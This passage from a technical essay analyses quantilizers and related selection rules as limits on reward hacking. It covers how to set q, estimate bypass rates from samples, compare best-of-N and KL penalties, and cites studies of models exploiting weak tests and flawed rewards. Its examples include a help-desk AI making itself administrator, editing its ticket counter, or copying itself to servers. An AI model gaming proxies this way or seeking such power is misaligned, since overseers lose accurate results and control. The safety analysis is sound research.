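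The odds grow exponentially only if a step keeps helping. For example, a help-desk system that makes itself an administrator has more ways to close every later ticket. Stealing a password that expires within the hour gives it more ways to close tickets only during that hour, so the theft multiplies the odds by some factor once. Kwa expects real steps that increase a system's power to keep helping, and gives the example of a system that copies itself onto 1,000 servers and has more options for as long as the copies run.

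The game also assumes a very bad builder. Half of γ's bricks are wobbly, so harmless success depends on a long run of luck, and killing the operator removes the need for luck. In the last row of the table, a competent builder completes a 100-step tower without harm about 37% of the time, and the chance of harm given success is less than 2 in 10¹⁸. We should therefore expect the effect in tasks that people rarely complete by ordinary means and that extra power would make much easier. The figure of 65 steps applies only to this game. The game also leaves out human oversight and any tendency of training to favour some plans over others.

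### Choices made one after another

With a long plan, the designer also has to decide whether to quantilize it as a whole or one choice at a time. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

Taylor's example has two identical games. In each, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution γ is uniform. Quantilizing each game separately at q = 12.5% means drawing both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. These pairs fill a square with an area of 1/64, so each is 64 times as likely as under γ. If all the cost is in that square, the expected cost is also 64 times as high as under γ. Quantilizing the two games together at 12.5% means drawing from all pairs whose sum is at least 1.5. These pairs fill a triangle with an area of 1/8, so the expected cost is 8 times as high as under γ. The average total score is also lower,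 at 1.667 instead of 1.875.

For n separate choices, the factor can reach 1/qⁿ. A hundred separate draws at q = 0.01 can therefore make a particular sequence 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as under γ. An answer to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* notes that chaining together 100 actions at the 99th percentile is different from picking a policy at the 99th percentile. In experiments by Khattar and colleagues, robots chose a new movement up to 40 times per run. With larger N, more runs contained at least two unsafe movements that the simulator had predicted to be safe.

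The factor stays at 1/q if the harm from a sequence is the sum of the harms from its parts. Quantilizing the help desk separately each day at q = 0.1 produces ten times as many bypass days as the technicians do, however many days this continues. But customers may put up with one bad day and leave after two in a row. The technicians have two bypass days in a row with probability 0.02², or 0.04%. The daily quantilizer raises this a hundredfold, to 4%.

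If the company quantilizes two-day plans at q = 0.1 instead, the chance of two bypass days is 0.4%, ten times the technicians' figure. The expected number of bypass days is still 0.4. The quantilizer solves 101 problems over the two days instead of 128, but the company gets better protection against harm that depends on the combination of days.

Taylor also gives an extreme example of such harm. Every minute, a trading system buys or sells one share of Google, and γ gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the resulting file as a program. If the system chose its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI, it would never make a single trade more than twice as likely as γ does. If costs added up across trades, its expected cost would be at most double that of γ. But the harm comes entirely from the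 pattern, which for a program of n bits is 2ⁿ times as likely as under γ. Quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't produce this pattern except by an enormous coincidence. Still, a limit on each choice can't by itself rule out a disaster that depends on all of them.

When penalties do add up, the designer can account for how one choice affects the next if the system moves among a finite number of states and each state has an unknown penalty. The designer looks for the policy with the best average reward after a deduction for the largest ratio, across all states, of how often it visits a state to how often the base policy does. An algorithm can find this policy in polynomial time, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. For the trading system, though, a state would have to include every trade so far, so the number of states would double each minute.

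A system can also choose step by step and still quantilize the whole plan. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests working out the target distribution over complete plans, drawing the first action from it, and then drawing each later action given the earlier ones. In Taylor's two games, a player who draws 0.9 first then draws the second number from between 0.6 and 1, so that the pair adds up to at least 1.5. This gives the same distribution as drawing the pair at once. A commenter doubts that this method solves much in practice, since a space of policies can rarely be split up exactly.

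### Setting q

These considerations lead to a procedure:

1. Fix the unit of choice. It should be long enough to contain any combination of actions that could do harm together, and the system should make one draw per unit.
2. Decide how much expected cost is tolerable per unit, and estimate the expected cost of following γ for the same period.
3. Divide the second figure by the first. By the 1/q bound, the result is the smallest q that is sure to keep the cost tolerable. If it is above 1, the bound can't certify any q, and even copying γ costs too much.
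4. Check what the quantilizer achieves at this q and at larger values. If none of them is good enough for the job, decline the task.

Suppose a bypass day costs the company 1, and two in a row cost a further 100 in lost customers. The unit should then be at least two days. A real company might choose a longer unit, because two bypass days in a row can also fall in different units. The technicians' expected cost over two days is 0.04 from single days plus 0.04 from pairs, or 0.08 in total. If the company can tolerate an expected cost of 0.8, the smallest q it can use is 0.1.

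| q for the two-day plan | Problems solved in two days | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 0.08 |
| 0.28 | 110 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 4.40 |

A q of 0.28 works better here than the smallest permitted q, because the quantilizer solves more problems at about a third of the cost. Many of the two-day plans in the top tenth combine a bypass day with an ordinary day, and a larger q dilutes them with pairs of honest days. If the job requires 120 solved problems in two days, the company needs a q close to 0.01. The cost is then over five times what the company can tolerate, so it should turn the job down.

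It helps to decide how much harm is tolerable before looking at the scores. A commenter on the soft-optimization proposal warns that people will always be tempted to let a system optimize slightly more. Each increase does little extra damage, and people may not notice that they have gone too far until it is too late.

The system itself can be built to decline a task. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, the version of the agent that chooses among policies returns a failure message if no suitable policy meets its reward threshold. A system like this may usually refuse some ambitious tasks, such as curing cancer, because it would have to do something unlikely under any distribution of ordinary human actions.

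A designer who follows the procedure would not build Kwa's tower with the clumsy operator. With N = 65 and a tolerated death risk of one in a million, the smallest allowed q is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹³. The successful plans have a total mass of about 2 × 10⁻³⁹, so a quantilizer at that q would almost never finish the tower. With the competent builder's γ, the same tolerance allows any q down to 10⁻¹² for a 100-step tower, and a quantilizer with a q of 0.37 would finish it nearly every time.

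## How to estimate the bypass share from samples

The help desk's bypass share came straight from a table of probabilities. A company that uses a trained model as its base distribution has no such table, but it can draw plans from the model and check them before the system carries any of them out:

1. Choose q, the proxy and the rule for what counts as a bypass.
2. Draw a large number of actions from γ, score them all and keep the top fraction q.
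3. Check whether each kept action serves the goal.
4. Divide the number of bypasses by the number of actions checked, and report the result with a 95% confidence interval.

With the original help desk's γ, 1,000 draws at q = 0.1 leave 100 plans to check. If 20 of them are bypasses, the estimate is 20% and the interval runs from about 13% to 29%. To estimate the share to within one percentage point, the company would have to check about 6,000 plans out of 60,000 draws.

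The samples have to come from the distribution the quantilizer will use, not from the people whose behavior that distribution models. As the hospital example showed, the checker also has to judge what a plan would do if the system carried it out.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the company checks 300 top plans and finds no bypass. If the true share were s, the chance of this would be (1 − s)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when s is about 1%. With any larger share, the company would have found at least one bypass more than 95% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean checks. If the company finds one bypass among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

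The 95% describes the method, which sets the limit too low at most one time in 20, whatever the true share is. This calculation doesn't start from a guess about the share, so it doesn't use the principle of indifference.

| Upper limit on the bypass share | Plans to check, all clean | Draws at q = 0.1 | Draws at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
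| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 30 million | 300 million |

Ranking the plans first saves most of the checking. At q = 0.01, the company could check all 30,000 draws without ranking them. If they were all clean, the mass of bypasses under γ would be at most 0.01%, and dividing by q gives the same limit of 1%. This takes 100 times as many checks because 99% of them go to plans the quantilizer would never pick.

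The company has to choose q before it sees the results. If it tries 20 values and reports the one that looks safest, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The checked plans also have to be independent draws. Suppose the 300 plans deal with only 30 different ticket queues, ten plans for each, and some queues lead to bypasses far more often than others. The sample may then be little more informative than 30 independent checks, which would put the limit near 10%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example of severe clustering. The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems right. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve 96% of them given ten attempts at each. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems.

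### What the checker misses

A checker that recognises only half of all bypasses will report half the true share, so 300 checks that find no bypasses give an upper limit of 2% instead of 1%. The company can estimate the recognition rate by slipping known bypasses into the batch, but only for kinds of bypass it already knows about. A larger sample doesn't help with kinds that the checker can't recognise at all.

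Adding more checkers may not help either. Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones. Taking the majority of nine such calls raised these figures to 53.4% and 95.5%, so the accepted answers were hardly more reliable. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote did help, accepting a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones.

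Suppose the company checked its plans with a judge that had the single-call rates from MATH-500, catching 49.3% of bypasses and wrongly flagging 6.9% of good plans. A true bypass share of 10% would show up as 11%, and a true share of 1% as 7%, nearly all of it false alarms. If people then reviewed every flagged plan, they could remove the false alarms, but the estimates would drop to about 5% and 0.5% because the review would not include the bypasses the judge missed.

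Even with a perfect checker, a sample can miss rare actions that carry most of the cost. On the retrained help desk at q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks the record-wiping plan one time in 10,000, so a sample of 300 plans will miss it 97% of the time. When it does, the company will estimate an expected cost of about 0.1 a day instead of about 100. The company would need 30,000 checks, from 3 million draws, for a 95% chance of seeing the plan at least once. So it should also multiply the worst possible cost of a single plan by the upper limit on the share. Here that gives 1% of 1,000,000, or 10,000 a day, which is far too high but doesn't falsely reassure anyone.

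### Code that passes its tests

Computer programs are a good case for measuring the bypass share because researchers can check them with a second, stricter set of tests. Suppose a language model writes a program, and the proxy is whether the program passes a few unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. A wrong program that passes these unit tests is a bypass action.

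Let p be the model's accuracy, meaning the chance that a program it writes is correct, and let f be the chance that a wrong program passes. If correct programs always pass, a fraction p + (1 − p)f of all programs pass, and the wrong share among them is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

This is the bypass share of a quantilizer that keeps every passing program. The numerator is the mass of bypasses, and the denominator is the quantilizer's q. If one wrong program in ten passes (f = 0.1), the wrong share is 6.25% for a model with p = 0.6 and 65.5% for a model with p = 0.05. The tests and their error rate are the same in both cases, but the weaker model writes many more wrong programs for each correct one.

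Generating programs until one passes doesn't change this share, because every attempt is a fresh draw from the same distribution. With p = 0.05, one attempt yields a correct passing program 5% of the time and a wrong passing one 9.5% of the time. If the model gets up to ten attempts, the chances are 27% and 52%. The extra attempts make a submission more likely, but 65.5% of submissions are still wrong. Iyengar proves a general version of this result that also covers tests that reject some correct programs.

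Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, for models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. They used simple programming tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. A program passed if it met the original unit tests, and it counted as correct if it also met the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For most models, they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. One wrong program that passed was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests for that task contained only whole numbers.

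The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some models this share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

They also found that the wrong share rises with the number of attempts when a model works on many tasks. The formula still holds for each single task. A model usually passes the tests for easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where passing programs are more often wrong. In the figures they fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, the model gets 87% of programs right on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% on hard ones, and a quarter of its wrong programs pass. By the formula, the wrong share is 3.6% on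 easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. Across all tasks, it is 16% among programs that pass on the first attempt, 42% among those that first pass on the second, and 58% among those that first pass on the third. If the model keeps trying until every task has a passing program, 28% of its submissions are wrong.

How many attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with the benefit of a correct one. If the two are equal, an attempt is worthwhile as long as less than half of the programs that pass at that attempt are wrong, so with these figures the model should stop after two. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the wrong share has to be below one in 11, and even the first attempt isn't worth making. Stroebl and colleagues also find that no attempt is worthwhile at that ratio for almost all the models they tested.

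### Two rates with one name

Iyengar reanalysed the same HumanEval and MBPP programs in October 2026 and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that stronger models produce more wrong answers that pass fixed tests. On HumanEval, the rate rises from 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rate's rank correlation with accuracy is 0.97, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On MBPP, it is 0.95 across ten models.

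Both papers report what they call a false-positive rate, but they calculate it differently. Iyengar divided the number of wrong programs that pass by the number of all wrong programs, which gives f, while Stroebl and colleagues divided it by the number of all passing programs, which gives the bypass share. The abstract by Stroebl and colleagues mentions a strong correlation between accuracy and the false-positive rate but doesn't give its direction. Iyengar describes the rise in f as a replication of that correlation.

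The formula shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model has an accuracy of 10% and a strong one 85% (invented figures), and that f is the lowest value Iyengar measured for the weak model and the highest for the strong one. Wrong programs then make up 12% of the weak model's passing programs and 5% of the strong model's. A wrong program by the strong model is about 20 times as likely to pass, perhaps because it is more often nearly right, but the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

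To estimate the bypass share, a designer needs the second rate, which Stroebl and colleagues measured. The value of f also depends on the model being tested, not just on the tests. If the company measured f on the weak model and then switched to the strong one, it would wrongly predict a share of 0.3% instead of 5%. Iyengar recommends remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the system that generates the answers changes.

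Adjusting the threshold can remove the effect when answers get a graded score, but pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two models' wrong answers under 19 reward models (systems trained to score answers). At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each of the two models, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did.

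### A quantilizer trained on recordings

In the code experiments, researchers could draw as many programs as they liked. Carey had only recordings of people playing Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball, and had to train the quantilizers on them. For each value of q, a neural network learned to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy scores. The values were 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. (The paper's methods section gives a narrower range, but the results include 0.01.)

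| Task | Recordings | Left at q = 0.01 | Compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | about 9 | quantilizers somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | about 38 | much better at q = 0.01, little difference at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | about 4 | quantilizers somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the proxy-maximizing systems on every task, but on two tasks a designer would have done better by copying the players and ignoring the proxy.

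Part of the explanation may be that a small q leaves little data. Hopper had by far the most recordings, and it is the only task where q = 0.01 clearly helped. Carey attributes this to the quality of Hopper's high-scoring recordings, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations. In Video Pinball, the proxy score didn't clearly rise as q fell. An exact quantilizer's proxy score can never fall as q falls, so the trained systems were probably only rough approximations of quantilizers.

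The bypass share is also hard to estimate from so few recordings. Carey had a program that detected when the ball was trapped between the bumpers, so checking each recording was easy. But even if none of the top four Video Pinball recordings used the trick, the 95% upper limit on its share would be 53%. A network trained on four clean recordings might also learn to trap the ball by accident.

The company should therefore repeat the check on the finished system. If it has trained a network to act as the quantilizer, it can draw 300 plans directly from the network instead of drawing 30,000 and discarding most of them. The result will also reflect any errors that training introduced.

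### Bypasses too rare for plain sampling

Plain sampling becomes impractical when even a very small bypass share matters. Estimating a probability of one in a billion to within about 10% takes around 100 billion draws, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have recently developed methods for language models that need less computation. The company could use them to estimate the mass of bypasses in the top fraction, then divide by q to get the bypass share.

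Most of these methods use importance sampling, which draws from an altered distribution that produces the rare action more often and then corrects for the change. On the original help desk, γ gives the script a probability of 0.001. Suppose the company builds an altered model that runs the script 10% of the time. The script is then 100 times too common, so each appearance counts as 0.01. In 1,000 draws it appears about 100 times, for a total of about 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct 0.001. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 draws for the same precision.

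The altered model may miss some kinds of bypass. Suppose there is a second bypass plan, also with a probability of 0.001 under γ, that the altered model picks only once in 100,000 draws. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not contain it. The company will then estimate a total of 0.001 when the truth is 0.002, and nothing in the sample will look wrong. If the plan does turn up once, its weight of 100 will push the estimate to about 0.1. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual diagnostics can look healthy even when the sample misses an entire way for the event to happen. The limit from a clean plain sample doesn't have this problem, because it covers every kind of bypass that the checker would recognise.

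Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the approach on harmful answers. They first showed that checking only one answer per question can miss harmful behavior. They asked five models 313 harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions.

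The researchers shifted the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then reweighted the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals. A language model also judged the answers, so its mistakes affect the estimates. The researchers add that a capable enough misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection.

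They also found that the probabilities depend heavily on the wording of the question. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million. Among 25 rewordings of that question, none designed to trick the model, the highest estimate was 28%. If the company uses a prompted model as γ, it therefore has to estimate the bypass share with the exact prompt the system will use and over the range of tickets customers send.

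Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the model to produce them, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Their test events, such as a particular word appearing in a short text, were simple enough that the true probabilities could be calculated another way. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 draws with GPT-2 Small to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Even with retraining included, plain sampling took over 800 times as much compute.

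The compute savings were much smaller for more complicated events. When three given words all had to appear in any order, the best result used one-eleventh as much compute as plain sampling, and for common events retraining used more compute than it saved. The larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters. A bypass plan is usually harder to define than a word, so the help desk should expect savings closer to the lower figures.

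Other methods keep the original model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes changing existing outputs step by step towards the rare event. Yang and colleagues tested this method and found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let the original model write many outputs in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, they copy the partial outputs that seem to be heading for the rare event, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so the estimate stays correct on average.

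For an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that chose which outputs to copy by the harm score alone was less efficient than plain sampling, because early in a text the score is a poor predictor of how the text will continue. Single estimates, each from over 14,000 samples, had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

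With this method, a company that discovers a new kind of bypass after an audit can recount its saved weighted samples under the new definition without drawing more. Liu and colleagues reused their old samples after widening the definition of the rare event to cover over six times as much probability. Their estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while two methods that had aimed their sampling at the original event were off by about 60%.

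## How to judge counts about other ways of selecting actions

Claims about other kinds of AI systems often depend on counts too. Some people argue that most plans for an ambitious goal are dangerous, or that most goals would lead a machine to resist shutdown. Three questions help to tell whether such a count supports a probability:

1. What does the argument count?
2. What weights does it give to the things it counts?
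3. How do the selecting system's own probabilities relate to those weights?

Belrose and Pope's objection about indifference applies to any argument that has no answer to the second question. An argument with exact weights can still fail at the third question, because the system may select actions in some other way.

### Upper and lower limits

Let γ(a) be the weight of action a in the count, and p(a) the probability that the system picks it. The ratio p(a)/γ(a) is the factor by which selection raises or lowers the action's probability. If this ratio is at most K for every bypass action, the chance of a bypass is at most K times the bypass mass. Anyone who claims that a system is safe because bypasses are rare needs an upper limit like K.

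A claim that a selection method is dangerous needs a lower limit on how likely the method makes each bad action, relative to the base distribution. Suppose bypasses make up 99% of the base distribution's probability mass. Without a lower limit, the system might still never choose one. If selection leaves each bypass at least half as likely as before, the chance of a bypass is at least 49.5%.

An upper limit on how often the system serves the goal also gives a lower limit on how often it bypasses the goal. If only 1% of the base distribution's mass serves the goal and selection makes no action more than ten times as likely, the system serves the goal at most 10% of the time and bypasses it at least 90% of the time. With a factor of 100, the upper limit becomes 100%, so this reasoning gives no lower limit.

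For a quantilizer, the upper and lower limits are both 1/q for every action above the cut-off, so the count gives the exact bypass share rather than a range.

### Rules that use only the proxy

Many selection rules use no information about an action except its score. They multiply each action's weight under γ by some function w of the proxy and rescale the results:

p(a) = γ(a)·w(U(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now take all the actions with one particular score u. They share the same multiplier, w(u)/Z, so it cancels out when we work out what part of their probability belongs to bypasses. At each score, the bypass share is therefore the same as under γ. Selection changes how often the system gets each score, but not the proportion of bypasses among the actions with that score.

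If s(u) is the bypass share at score u under γ, and p(u) is the chance that the system selects an action with that score, the overall chance of a bypass is the sum of p(u)·s(u) over all scores. A designer who has estimated s(u) once can use it for every rule of this kind. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* makes a similar simplification by reducing each response to its rank under the base model and treating true reward as a function of that rank.

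If the company caps the help desk's score at 80 tickets, for example, the bypass share at that score is 20%. No rule based only on the score can raise the overall bypass share above 20%, or lower it below 20% among the days when the help desk scores 80.

Best-of-N sampling also has this property. Once we know the winning score, the winner is a draw from γ among the actions with that score. This is why sampling programs until one passes its unit tests doesn't change the share of wrong programs among those that pass.

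Best-of-N also makes no action more than N times as likely as it is under the base distribution γ. An action a can be selected only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most Nγ(a). Taylor's bound therefore holds with N in place of 1/q.

There is a lower limit as well, for actions near the top. If actions with a total mass of t score higher than action a, and a itself has a small mass, best-of-N picks a with a probability of about

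N·γ(a)·(1 − t)ᴺ⁻¹.

Within the top 1/N of the mass, t is at most 1/N, so the last factor is at least 1/e, or about 0.37. Best-of-N therefore makes every action there between 0.37N and N times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If bypasses fill the top 1/N, best-of-N will choose one at least 37% of the time.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that the number of draws needed to find a rare bypass depends on its base probability. On the original help desk, the script has a base probability of 0.001 and the highest score, so best-of-N picks it whenever it is drawn. This happens 1% of the time at N = 10, 63% at N = 1,000 and almost always at N = 10,000.

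### What more draws do to best-of-N

The same formula applies to a rare good response, so a designer who increases N to find better responses also finds more errors in the proxy. Huang and colleagues put the two effects into one limit. As before, ε is the square root of the proxy's average squared error under the base model, and C measures how thinly the base model covers the target policy. If R is the highest possible reward, and N is large enough compared with C, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most about

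R·C·ln(R/ε)/N + ε√N,

ignoring constant factors. The first term shrinks as N grows, because the draws are more likely to include a response as good as the target's. The second term grows, because more of the winning scores are overestimates.

At the best N, the shortfall of best-of-N is proportional to ε to the power of 2/3, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general. Their more cautious rule has a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001 and we ignore all other factors, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the cautious rule. In an experiment with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of the cautious rule levelled off.

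Best-of-N does much better if no response is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the target as under the base model. If the target is a quantilizer, that number is 1/q. Best-of-N can then match the cautious rule's dependence on ε, up to a logarithmic factor, if N is somewhat larger than 1/q.

The variant that Sriraman and Block designed to eliminate reward hacking is a quantilizer. They looked for the policy that maximizes expected proxy score minus a penalty on any probability above M times the base model's. That policy samples from the top 1/M of the base distribution, so q is 1/M. In practice, the system draws N responses, keeps the best N/M and picks one of those at random. Each event's probability is then within 1/N of its value under the exact quantilizer.

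Sriraman and Block measure the proxy's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two base responses is better. Their upper bound on how often best-of-N loses comparisons it should win multiplies this error rate by roughly N. The bound for the quantilizer multiplies it by M instead. M stays the same when N grows, so extra draws make the sampling more accurate without making the selection stronger. They still expect best-of-N to remain the usual method when people can tune N, since the two methods perform similarly in other respects.

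### A penalty for moving away from γ

The KL penalty common in language model training restrains only the average of ln(p(a)/γ(a)) over the actions the system picks, so the ratio p(a)/γ(a) for a rare action can still be enormous.

Suppose a system picks one action 10% of the time and otherwise copies γ, which gives that action a probability of one in a billion. The system's KL divergence from γ is only 1.75 nats, although it makes the action 100 million times as likely. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 may have a KL divergence of up to 2.30 nats, but it makes no action more than ten times as likely. For best-of-N, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites ln N − (N − 1)/N as an upper limit on the KL divergence, which is 1.40 nats at N = 10.

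The ideal solution under a penalty of strength β gives each action a probability proportional to γ(a)·exp(U(a)/β). This rule also adjusts γ using only the proxy, so among actions with the same score, the share that are bypasses is the same as under γ. The table compares it with the other rules on the original help desk.

| Rule | Average score | Problems solved | Bypass share | Largest increase in any action's probability |
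|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 83 | 64 | 20% | × 10 |
| Best-of-N, N = 10 | 74 | 57 | 18% | × 9.96 |
| KL penalty, β = 20 | 64 | 50 | 15% | × 9.4 |
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 82 | 39 | 44% | × 35 |

The first three rules stay within a factor of ten, and the quantilizer scores highest among them, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies. With β = 10, the KL penalty gives almost the same score as the quantilizer but more than twice as many bypasses. The penalty still favours higher-scoring actions within the top tenth, where the quantilizer treats all actions alike.

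Scores on this help desk range only from 40 to 100, so with a KL penalty, no action becomes more than exp(range/β) times as likely as under γ, which is about 20 times for β = 20. This protection disappears if a rare action has an enormous score. Suppose γ is a learned model that assigns a probability of one in a trillion to editing the ticket database so that the counter reads 10,000. Choosing the edit every day incurs a KL penalty of about 550 points but raises the score by more than 9,900. The ideal solution with β = 20 therefore makes the edit practically every day. Best-of-N with N = 10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 each make it at most once in 100 billion days on average.

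Huang and colleagues' cautious rule penalizes the chi-squared divergence instead. An action's weight then rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, not exponentially. With β = 20, the edit becomes about 500 times as likely, so the system makes it about once every two billion days.

Another remedy is to replace each score by its rank under γ, so that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 then makes no action more than about ten times as likely as it is under γ. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* assumes this even spread when it shows that best-of-N with a randomly varying N comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal solution. The paper treats the assumption as nearly harmless because a designer can always convert scores to ranks. This is right for best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores. But a designer who applies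 a KL penalty to the raw scores can lose the limit on how much more likely an action becomes.

### How training departs from the ideal solution

Developers usually train with policy gradient methods, which sample outputs from the current model and adjust it to make those with above-average reward more likely. These methods may not reach the ideal solution, and during training they can change the bypass share even among outputs with equal scores.

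Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple version of this training. Each output has a weight, and the model picks outputs in proportion to their weights. If training can adjust each weight separately, the logarithm of an output's weight changes at a rate equal to

(the output's current probability) × (its reward − the current average reward).

The weights of more likely outputs therefore grow faster than those of rarer outputs with the same reward. The formula implies that for any two outputs with equal rewards, the difference between their values of 1/weight stays constant.

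In the help desk example, with credit capped at 80 tickets and the two bypass plans treated as one, the shared repair starts with a weight of 0.08 and the bypass with 0.02. The difference between their reciprocals is 50 − 12.5 = 37.5. By the time the repair's weight has risen tenfold to 0.8, the bypass's weight has risen only to about 0.026, so the bypass's share at that score has fallen from 20% to 3%. If the starting weights were swapped, its share would rise from 80% to 97%. The ideal solution would keep the share at its starting value in both cases.

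Shang and colleagues also prove a result that comes close to a safety guarantee. If the proxy differs from the true reward only on outputs that are improbable before training, then training on the proxy gives nearly the same model as training on the true reward, even if every output contributes to the updates. This limits how many bypasses the proxy's errors can add.

The permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, features are standard-sized, and we want the two models to differ by at most one percentage point in the probability of any event. The wrongly scored outputs can then have a total starting probability of at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ for one unit of training time, about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for two, and about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ for five. The proof also assumes exact updates, a single input and a much simpler model than a neural network.

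Good outputs can also become rarer during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the base model gives the best responses a probability of at least one in six, so best-of-N would find one within a few draws. Policy gradient training first makes these responses exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and may then take exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal model doesn't prevent this.

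Their remedy is to reset the penalty's reference point to the most recent model from time to time. This helps the model reach good responses, but it loosens any limit relative to the original γ. If each stage makes an action up to ten times as likely, six stages can make it a million times as likely.

Experiments confirm that the starting rate of bypasses isn't enough to predict what training will do. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small language models on coding problems whose tests had known loopholes. In 325 runs, they recorded the first time that at least half of the sampled programs exploited a loophole. A model that exploited loopholes more often before training could take much longer to reach that point. The same starting model reached it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem.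 Models reached it sooner with more attempts per problem, and also when easy problems came before hard ones.

Deng and colleagues could still predict the timing with a simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model. Its error was about 11% when predicting the typical time for new training set-ups of the larger model. So we can learn how training changes the starting probabilities, but this takes data from training runs as well as a count under γ.

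*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that gave the reward different flaws. Models began to exploit these flaws anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and they started later when the flawed behaviour seldom occurred together with real success at the task.

### A maximizer with one best action

For a maximizer with a single best action, the ratio p(a)/γ(a) can be arbitrarily large for that action and is zero for all others. Since the ratio has no useful upper or lower bound, we can't infer anything about the maximizer's choice from a count of actions unless we also assume something about where the highest score lies.

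Suppose a list has 1,000 plans, and 990 of them are bypasses. If all the scores are independent draws from the same distribution, each plan is equally likely to score highest, so the maximizer has a 99% chance of choosing a bypass. Now suppose instead that honest plans score uniformly between 0 and 100, but spot checks limit bypass plans to scores uniformly between 0 and 90. There is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten honest plans scores above 90, in which case an honest plan wins. Otherwise, all 1,000 plans are again equally likely to score highest. The chance of a bypass is therefore only about 35%, even though the list of plans is the same.

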